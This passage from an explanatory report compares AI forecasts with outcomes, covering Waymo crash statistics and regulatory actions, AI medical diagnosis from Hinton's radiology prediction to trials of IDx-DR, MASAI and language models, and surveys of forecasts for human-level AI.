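Driverless trucks are further behind. In 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though it said the observer did not drive.

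### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Several research groups have compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first large comparison, which Kusano and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2024. Another team compared liability insurance claims, which do not depend on whether anyone called the police. The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports the study's main result.

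| Comparison | Driverless miles | What the researchers counted | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for injuries | 92% fewer |
| IIHS, 2026 | Nearly 50 million | Crashes that people would usually report to police | 68% fewer |
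| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. Federal rules require the company to report every crash in which somebody claims an injury or an airbag opens, and it divides the number of those crashes by its driverless miles. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of total traffic, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use and excluding motorways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. On this basis, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo had about three.

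One of these steps depends on a rough estimate. Because police never hear about some injury crashes, Waymo raises the figure for human drivers by assuming that 32% go unreported. The company acknowledges that the true share may vary by city. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to its figure for serious injuries.

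IIHS separately read the descriptions in 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024 to decide which crashes people would have reported. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Both analyses use reports that the companies file, so any error in those reports would affect both, but a company that hid injury crashes from the regulator would take a serious legal risk.

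The advantage was less even across cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the IIHS results as 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged vehicles. Together they suggest that Waymo's cars there reduce injury crashes much more than crashes that only damage vehicles.

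Waymo's cars do best in situations where people tend to misjudge speed or stop paying attention. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404. Levy and Murnane had chosen a turn at a junction as their example of something computers would struggle with. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, because Waymo's cars can do little about the driver behind them. According to the abstract of the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, but are hit from behind only 40% less often.

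A fairer comparison might be with a careful driver in a new car, since the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old vehicles. The insurance study made part of this comparison, using recent cars with modern safety aids, and Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

Waymo's cars are probably safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The evidence does not cover motorways, snow, or cars made by Tesla and Zoox.

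### Suspensions, recalls and remote help

Regulators and companies have taken driverless cars off the road several times. In 2023 a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company did not fully disclose what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

Waymo's problems have mostly involved unusual road conditions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several:

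- In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses that were stopped with their lights flashing.
- In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets.
- The same month it stopped using motorways in four cities, after cars failed to recognise roadworks and closed ramps. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over this in June.

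Motorway rides resumed at the end of July, but the problem came back. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a different motorway (dates from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's motorways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the roadworks incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped driverless motorway trips in its other markets.

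The ban supports the worry about relying on common crashes to predict rare ones. Any one car will rarely encounter construction workers standing on a motorway, but a mistake there could easily kill someone. The ban is also consistent with the crash figures, because the human figures leave out motorways and a car can behave dangerously without hitting anyone.

A rising number of crashes is weaker evidence of a problem when the number of cars is also rising. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year. But the company had put many more cars on the road, and the newspaper found that crashes per mile were falling.

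The cars also still need human help. In Brooks's account, Waymo has staff who talk to passengers, others who send instructions to a car that is stuck, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that remote help was "believed to be every few miles". The California data suggest that it is less frequent. Remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The true rate may be somewhat higher if the count leaves out help given to moving cars.

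At that rate, remote staff probably cost little compared with paying a driver for every trip. But the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so a fleet that drives twice as far will need about twice as much help until the software improves.

### The promises scored at each milestone

The companies promised cars without drivers, so only a trip on public roads with nobody on board who could take over counts as a demonstration here. Google did this in Austin in 2015, when a blind man rode alone in a car with no steering wheel. Unsupervised service began in 2020. Kusano and colleagues published good evidence of parity with human drivers in 2024.

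| Promises due in | Demonstration (2015) | Unsupervised service (2020) | Parity (2024) | Widespread use (not reached) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: Brin, and Musk's first | 2 years too late | 3 years too early | 7 years too early | At least 9 years too early |
| 2019: General Motors | 4 years too late | 1 year too early | 5 years too early | At least 7 years too early |
| 2020: Musk's second | 5 years too late | Correct | 4 years too early | At least 6 years too early |
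| 2021: Ford and Lyft | 6 years too late | 1 year too late | 3 years too early | At least 5 years too early |

In the table, each date counts as a forecast for the whole industry, which is generous to the forecasters. Musk's promise of autonomy by 2017 was about Tesla, whose unsupervised service began in 2026, so it was nine years too early. General Motors was three years too early even if Cruise's small service in San Francisco counts as fulfilling its forecast. Musk's million robotaxis and Zimmer's majority of Lyft rides describe widespread use, so they belong in the last column. Ford's promise also belongs there if "mass-produced" is taken literally.

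The executives were therefore fairly good at forecasting when the technology would first work without a driver, but bad at forecasting how soon it would be common and which company would succeed.

The milestones also arrived in a different order from those in diagnosis. A computer matched doctors at diagnosis 46 years before one worked without them, but driverless taxis were serving the public about four years before researchers could show that they were as safe as human drivers. De Dombal's team needed only 304 patients to compare a program with surgeons. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers takes data from millions of miles of driving, and running a taxi service is by far the easiest way to collect it. The cars may have become as safe as human drivers well before 2024, but there was not yet enough data to show it.

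### Brooks's predictions from 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he wanted to counter what he saw as hype, including the belief that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. Most of his dates are the earliest he thought something could happen.

| Event | No earlier than | Result at the end of 2026 |
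|---|---|---|
| A motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Correct, and still no such lane |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Correct by his standard, but wrong by a few months if Waymo's 2020 service near Phoenix counts |
| Similar taxis in 10 major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Correct |
| Similar taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certain to be correct |
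| Driverless taxis that go from any point to any other in part of a major city | 2032 | Eight years too late if Waymo's San Francisco service counts, otherwise open |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a large area | 2027 | Almost certain to be correct |

Brooks concluded in January 2026 that his predictions across all subjects had held up well and that he had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. For driving, this verdict depends heavily on the 2032 prediction. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the service he described, but he does not count it, partly because people help the cars remotely and partly because Waymo often picks passengers up or drops them off some distance from where they want to be.

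Some readers think he is unfairly changing his criteria. In the Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering" and noted that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. That figure is the wrong one to use, because a disengagement means that the self-driving system was switched off, usually by a test driver, and a remote worker can help a car without switching it off. The rate of one assisted stop every 200 miles is more relevant, but it still supports the commenter's point, because few people would say a taxi driver couldn't drive if he phoned his office for advice that often.

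Brooks has a reasonable argument about what companies promised. In 2018 people generally understood "self-driving" to mean that no human would be involved at all, and much of the expected saving came from not paying anyone. But his strict definition is a poor test of whether a car can drive. The remote worker gives advice, such as telling the car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and the car does all the steering and braking. No human checks each action, so Waymo's service counts as unsupervised.

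He has also applied the definition unevenly. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services with remote operators towards his prediction about 50 cities, which he was going to get right anyway. If he applied the same rule to his 2032 prediction, he could no longer object to remote help, only to pick-up points.

Predictions that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date are also easier to get right than the executives' promises were, because they remain correct if the event never happens. They fail only if the forecaster underestimates progress, and Brooks's predictions with the most distant dates are most clearly at risk of this.

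Other sceptical claims were premature. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. A few months later, Waymo's weekly rides began a tenfold rise. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks wrote that Tesla's car without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment" and might never arrive. It was carrying passengers in Austin eight months later.

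## AI diagnosis since 2012

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that within five years machines would read medical scans better than radiologists, although it might take ten. He also said that people should stop training radiologists. That same year, Ford and Lyft set 2021 as their date for driverless cars.

A year after Hinton spoke, and before the date he forecast, a machine beat radiologists at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. But his date was too early for the whole job. By the end of 2026, nobody had shown that a machine was better across the whole range of scans, and the United States had more radiologists than when he spoke. Language models have since outscored doctors on written cases from most areas of medicine, but few studies have tested them on real patients.

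### How a machine learns to read a scan

Hinton had good reason to trust the method. In 2012 he and two of his students won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using a much larger neural network of the kind researchers had tried for diagnosing heart attacks in 1991.

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers that describe the pixels. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complicated ones. The last layer gives a number *p* between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the patient has the disease. During training, developers supply images with known diagnoses, and the program calculates how wrong each answer is:

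loss = −ln(p) if the patient has the disease

loss = −ln(1 − p) if the patient does not

If a patient has the disease and the network gives a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If it gives 0.8, the loss is 0.22. The program then works out how each of the network's millions of internal settings affected the loss, and changes each one slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of images, the network usually gives high probabilities for patients with the disease and low ones for everyone else. It does this without the kind of rules that MYCIN's developers had to write.

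Developers also have to choose a threshold, the minimum probability at which the system reports disease. A lower threshold raises the sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease whom the system identifies. It also lowers the specificity, which is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears.

A network can learn patterns that have nothing to do with disease. In her 2025 Works in Progress essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa mentions a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave in the image. She also reports that a model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. The Leeds program for abdominal pain had the same problem in the 1980s.

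### Hinton's forecast about accuracy

The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience in 2016 and remembers that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the reading of images from Hinton's advice about training. Gans argues that Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but that the advice depended on many things outside his field.

For single findings, the prediction came true early. CheXNet, a network released in 2017, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The radiologists had to work without the patient histories or earlier scans they would normally use. If that test counts, the prediction came true four years before the forecast date of 2021.

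But a model like CheXNet handles one question about one type of image. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but these conditions account for only a minority of the scans Americans have.

Progress may be slowing even on a single task. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a system that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that came to light between screenings, some of which may not have been visible on the mammogram.

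General-purpose models can attempt any scan. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues gave 50 difficult scans to radiologists, trainees and several models. The radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. About two months later, Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. With scores rising this quickly, the models of late 2026 may be much closer to the radiologists.

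The fairest reading of "do better than radiologists" is that machines would be better at most of the scans radiologists read. By that standard, 2021 was at least five years too early, and Hinton's longer estimate of ten years was also too short.

### His advice about training

All the available counts show that the number of American radiologists has grown. A Yale study found 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, according to *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Medicare records cited by Imaging Technology News (2024) show that the number rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. In Fortune (2026), the economist Christoph Herpfer puts growth over the last ten years at about 10% and says the country has a "huge shortage".

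In the Yale study, the number of radiologists grew only slightly faster than the population, from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The shortage comes mostly from higher demand, since an ageing population needs more scans.

Hospitals kept training radiologists despite Hinton's advice. They offered 1,239 first- and second-year places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them, according to AuntMinnie (2026). However, RT Medical (2026), a company that sells medical software, reports that applications have fallen 14% from their 2023 peak and suggests that uncertainty about AI is one possible reason. There were still about 1.6 applicants for each second-year place.

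Radiologists' pay has also risen. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35% in that time, so the real increase was about 10%. A later Medscape survey, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*, found an average of $571,000, the third highest of any medical specialty.

If the United States had followed the advice and stopped taking trainees in 2017, it would now be missing about 5,500 radiologists, or about one in seven. Training takes about five years, so the shortfall would have begun around 2022 and grown by 1,100 a year.

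Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, disagreed with Hinton. In November 2016 he told his profession's annual meeting that AI would augment radiologists, not make them obsolete (RSNA, *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology*, 2016). He had a stake in that conclusion, but his forecast held for the next ten years.

### Why radiologists are still needed

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Suppose AI took over all the reading and the other work grew in line with the number of scans. Each scan would then need 64% as much of a radiologist's time as before. The number of scans would have to rise by

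1 / 0.64 − 1 = 56%

to keep the same number of radiologists busy.

Scans have increased that much before. Hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, which made reading much faster, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that the 36% figure is misleading, because the working day in the study included meals and not every radiologist teaches or performs procedures. If reading takes up half of a radiologist's working time, scans would have to double.

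Hinton now gives much the same explanation. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he says that making scans cheaper to read leads to more scans, and that he did not know enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked talking to people and so took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

### The revised forecast

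Hinton has corrected the forecast several times. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In a talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had been off by about a factor of three. That would extend the forecast from five years to 15 and move the date to 2031.

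In June 2026 he expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He did not know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer. He also gave no date, so this forecast is weaker than the original because no particular year can prove it wrong.

Hinton also said in 2026 that he had thought of the original forecast only as part of a lecture at a hospital, not as a public statement. He did make it at a hospital, but also at a conference where someone filmed him. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him repeating it with the same five- and ten-year time frames, so it seems to have been his considered view.

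### The eye test that works without a doctor

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy, is closer to what Hinton had in mind, because no doctor has to look at the image. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, search for typical signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another program combines their results into a single answer.

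Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the diagnostic system at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took its photographs after four hours of training. Specialist photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images and a separate scan of the retina, which an expert reading centre graded without the computer. The system was therefore compared with experts who had much better images.

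The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. The system caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. Of the 238 people it referred to a specialist, 65 (about 27%) had only mild disease or none and did not need to go. These unnecessary referrals are a small drawback when the alternative may be no eye examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the examinations that doctors recommend.

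The system caught 87.2% of cases, whereas a nearly identical system had caught 97% in the laboratory. The margin of error runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the researchers' target of 85%. Another 40 people had no grading from the reading centre, and if the system was wrong about all of them, it caught only 80.7% of cases. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, although the independent reading centre limits how much that could have affected the result.

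For comparison, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. These figures suggest that the system is at least as good as an eye doctor at this one task, but no eye doctor examined the patients the system was tested on.

An eye doctor would also look for other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system raised no alert for six of them. It was not designed to find glaucoma, so a patient it clears has not had a full eye examination.

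### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening gives a reason to distrust good results in tests of diagnostic software. Mousa writes that in 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which it helped radiologists. By 2010, radiologists were using such software on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 43 clinics found that those with the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

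One reason may be that doctors relied too much on the software. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without the marks found 68%. The difference was largest when the software had missed the cancer, which suggests that doctors were reassured when they saw no mark.

The best evidence on modern software comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI cut the radiologists'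 reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which cover the two years after screening. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due.

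| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI screening would pass if its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed. But this is not good evidence that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the university's headline overstates the evidence if it refers to interval cancers.

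The improvement in sensitivity is more convincing, but its value to patients is uncertain. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Although AI screening found 76 more cancers, only 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would do more harm than good. Two years is too short to tell how many of the extra cancers are of each kind.

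MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can usually do the work of two, which is a large gain for a health service that is short of radiologists. Many Swedish regions have begun using the method. The trial did not test whether AI can replace radiologists, because at least one radiologist read each mammogram.

### Language models on written cases

An image classifier needs new training for each disease, whereas a language model gains some skill at diagnosis as a by-product of its general training. Researchers have tested this skill mainly with actors or with published cases.

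AMIE is a language model that Google trained further for medical conversations. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and type messages to either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including some for empathy.

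The conditions favored the AI over the doctors. Doctors rarely diagnose strangers by typing, and here they could not examine the patient, hear a cough or order a test. The patients were also actors who described their symptoms from a script.

Microsoft's study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), came closer to how doctors work, because the doctor or AI had to request information piece by piece. The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a short description, and the doctor or AI could then ask questions and order tests, each at a price, before giving a diagnosis. A language model supplied the answers from the published case and made up plausible results for tests the case did not mention.

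| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 with Microsoft's added program | 80% | $2,396 |

Microsoft's program had the model play a panel of doctors who discuss what to ask next. This barely changed accuracy but cut the cost by more than two-thirds, as the table shows. A more expensive setting reached 85.5% accuracy.

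The comparison with doctors is much less fair than it looks. The researchers did not let the doctors use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, partly because the cases and their answers are online. A general doctor who met one of these patients would normally look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. The journal also picks unusual cases, so the test left out healthy people and common illnesses, and could not show whether the machine would order expensive tests for someone with a cold.

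Another study of cases from the same journal suggests how much the ban on looking things up may matter. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff and colleagues asked 20 doctors to list up to ten possible diagnoses for each case. The list included the correct one in about 36% of cases when the doctors worked unaided, 44% when they could search the internet and 52% when they could use Google's model. The model did better alone, at 59%. Searching therefore closed about a third of the gap between unaided doctors and the model.

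Goh and colleagues found a similar result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The cases came from an unpublished set that Berner and colleagues had used to test four diagnostic programs in 1994, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them in training.

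A common explanation is that the doctors did not trust the model when it disagreed with them, or used it like a search engine. Both are plausible, and training the doctors could fix either problem. But the trial used only six cases, and someone had already selected the relevant facts and written them down. Selecting those facts may be the part of diagnosis where doctors have the biggest advantage.

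### Language models and real patients

Emergency departments provide a harder test because their records are messy. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues gave a model from OpenAI the records of nearly 80 patients at a Boston hospital. With only the information available on arrival, the model gave the right or a very close diagnosis in about two-thirds of cases. Two experienced doctors who read the same records did so in about half. Neither the doctors nor the model saw the patients. They relied on records made by other people, who had already questioned the patients and chosen what to write down.

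The largest study of real care took place at 15 clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without a model that checked the clinician's notes and warned of possible errors. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the model. There was no clear difference in how many patients said they felt better afterwards. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study.

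In 2026 Google reported its first test of AMIE with real patients. One hundred adults at an American academic hospital typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation and could stop it, but none had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Reviewers who did not know which was which rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but thought the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and better value.

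This study is the best evidence so far that a language model can match doctors on ordinary patients. But it was small and had no control group, and AMIE did not treat anyone. Patients well enough to type to a computer days before an appointment were also probably not in immediate danger.

The results are much worse when people use a model by themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. The model users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several. The models dated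 from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

### What is in service at the end of 2026

The FDA has different rules for software that helps a doctor and software that acts alone. Mousa explains that the maker of an assistive tool only has to show that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool rejects images it cannot read reliably. The difference is reasonable because a fault in autonomous software could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

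Nearly all the software on sale is assistive. Mousa counted more than 700 FDA-cleared radiology models in 2025, and a doctor must still read the scan and sign the report for almost all of them. Most of the autonomous systems are for diabetic eye disease:

- IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, may be used only for adults who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.
- EyeArt received FDA clearance in 2020. It caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in a study of 30,405 English screening visits, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*.
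- AEYE-DS is a newer system, which Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested on more than 1,200 patients. Several of them work for its maker.

European rules also allow some systems to act alone. ChestLink is allowed to report chest X-rays it classifies as clearly normal, and DERM is allowed to rule out skin cancer from a photograph of a mole.

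Use of the autonomous eye tests has been low. Wu and colleagues analyzed American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for AI eye screening from 2018 to mid-2023. The number has probably grown a lot since then, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to cover annual screening for most of the roughly 38 million Americans with diabetes.

Assistive AI is more common. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use it at all. In a 2026 survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, 66% of American doctors said they used AI daily or weekly, although that figure includes uses such as writing notes.

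Liability is another obstacle. If a doctor signs the report, the doctor's insurance covers a mistake. Mousa quotes a standard clause that excludes "diagnoses generated autonomously by software", and one insurer sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". IDx-DR's maker solved this problem by agreeing to pay for harm caused by its software's errors if the clinic follows the FDA's conditions. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. Such an agreement is easier to offer for one disease and one kind of photograph than for every illness.

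Contrary to another of Mousa's claims, a model no longer always needs new approval when its developer retrains it, because the FDA can now approve a plan for certain updates in advance. The plan can cover a better version of the same test, but not a new disease.

The four milestones give different results for a single disease and for diagnosis in general.

| Milestone | One disease, from an image | Whatever disease the patient has |
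|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1998 at the latest, software for mammograms | 1982, INTERNIST-1 on published cases |
| Parity | 2017, pneumonia on chest X-rays | About 2024 on written cases, with early signs of it on real patients in 2026 |
| Unsupervised service | 2018, diabetic eye disease | Disputed |
| Widespread use | Not reached | Not reached |

The disputed entry depends on whether chatbots count as diagnostic services. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and no doctor checks the replies. If ChatGPT counts, it is by far the largest such service in the world. But OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosis and, unlike IDx-DR's maker, does not accept liability for wrong answers. In Bean and colleagues' study, people who used a chatbot were no better than the other participants at working out what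 was wrong, which is another reason not to count it yet.

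## Forecasts of general intelligence since the 1970s, and surveys that also dated single tasks

The language models that now attempt diagnosis can also write computer programs, translate and solve hard mathematical problems, so people disagree about whether human-level AI has already arrived. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 23 said it had. Larger surveys use a much stricter definition, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The first of these surveys, in 2016, gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and the newest gives the same chance by 2042.

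That change is unusual, because earlier forecasters tended to place human-level AI about the same number of years away no matter when they made their forecasts. The wording of the question has an even larger effect. In the newest survey, researchers gave 2042 when asked about tasks and 2098 when asked about occupations. The 2016 forecasts for single tasks were too early in some cases and too late in others. Robots were slower than forecast to learn to fold laundry, while AI beat the best students in a university mathematics contest about 25 years earlier than forecast.

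### What collections of old predictions show

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that other researchers had collected from publications going back to 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Some forecasters meant a machine slightly below human level and others one far above it, but he did not adjust their dates, so the dates don't all refer to the same level of ability.

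The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Even so, 34 of the 95 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. One cynical explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) suggests a more innocent explanation, that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that less than 10 years is too soon without a clear path to it, and that more than 50 sounds overconfident. If either explanation is right, these dates are little evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

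The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might have the same faults, although 15 is a small sample. They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

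One of the paper's main results, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups because they had made predictions several times. The mistake does not affect the cluster around 20 years, which remains when the two groups are combined.

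Armstrong then compared four groups, and Grace published his figures.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. If the differences are real, they fit the selection bias that AI Impacts described.

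In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but still thought that experts were poor at this kind of forecasting. Many of their past predictions had failed, their predictions contradicted one another, and psychologists have found that people need certain conditions to develop expertise. The most important is prompt feedback, which nobody gets on a forecast of human-level AI. This is a good argument against trusting any one expert. The disagreement is weaker evidence against experts as a group. When dates range over a century, most must be wrong, but as AI Impacts points out, the distribution may still be informative.

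### A few forecasts, then a narrow circle of forecasters

After the early predictions by Simon, Good and Minsky failed, individual researchers almost stopped publishing dates for human-level AI. The collection that Muehlhauser reviewed contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated how much computing the human brain does and calculated when computers would match it.

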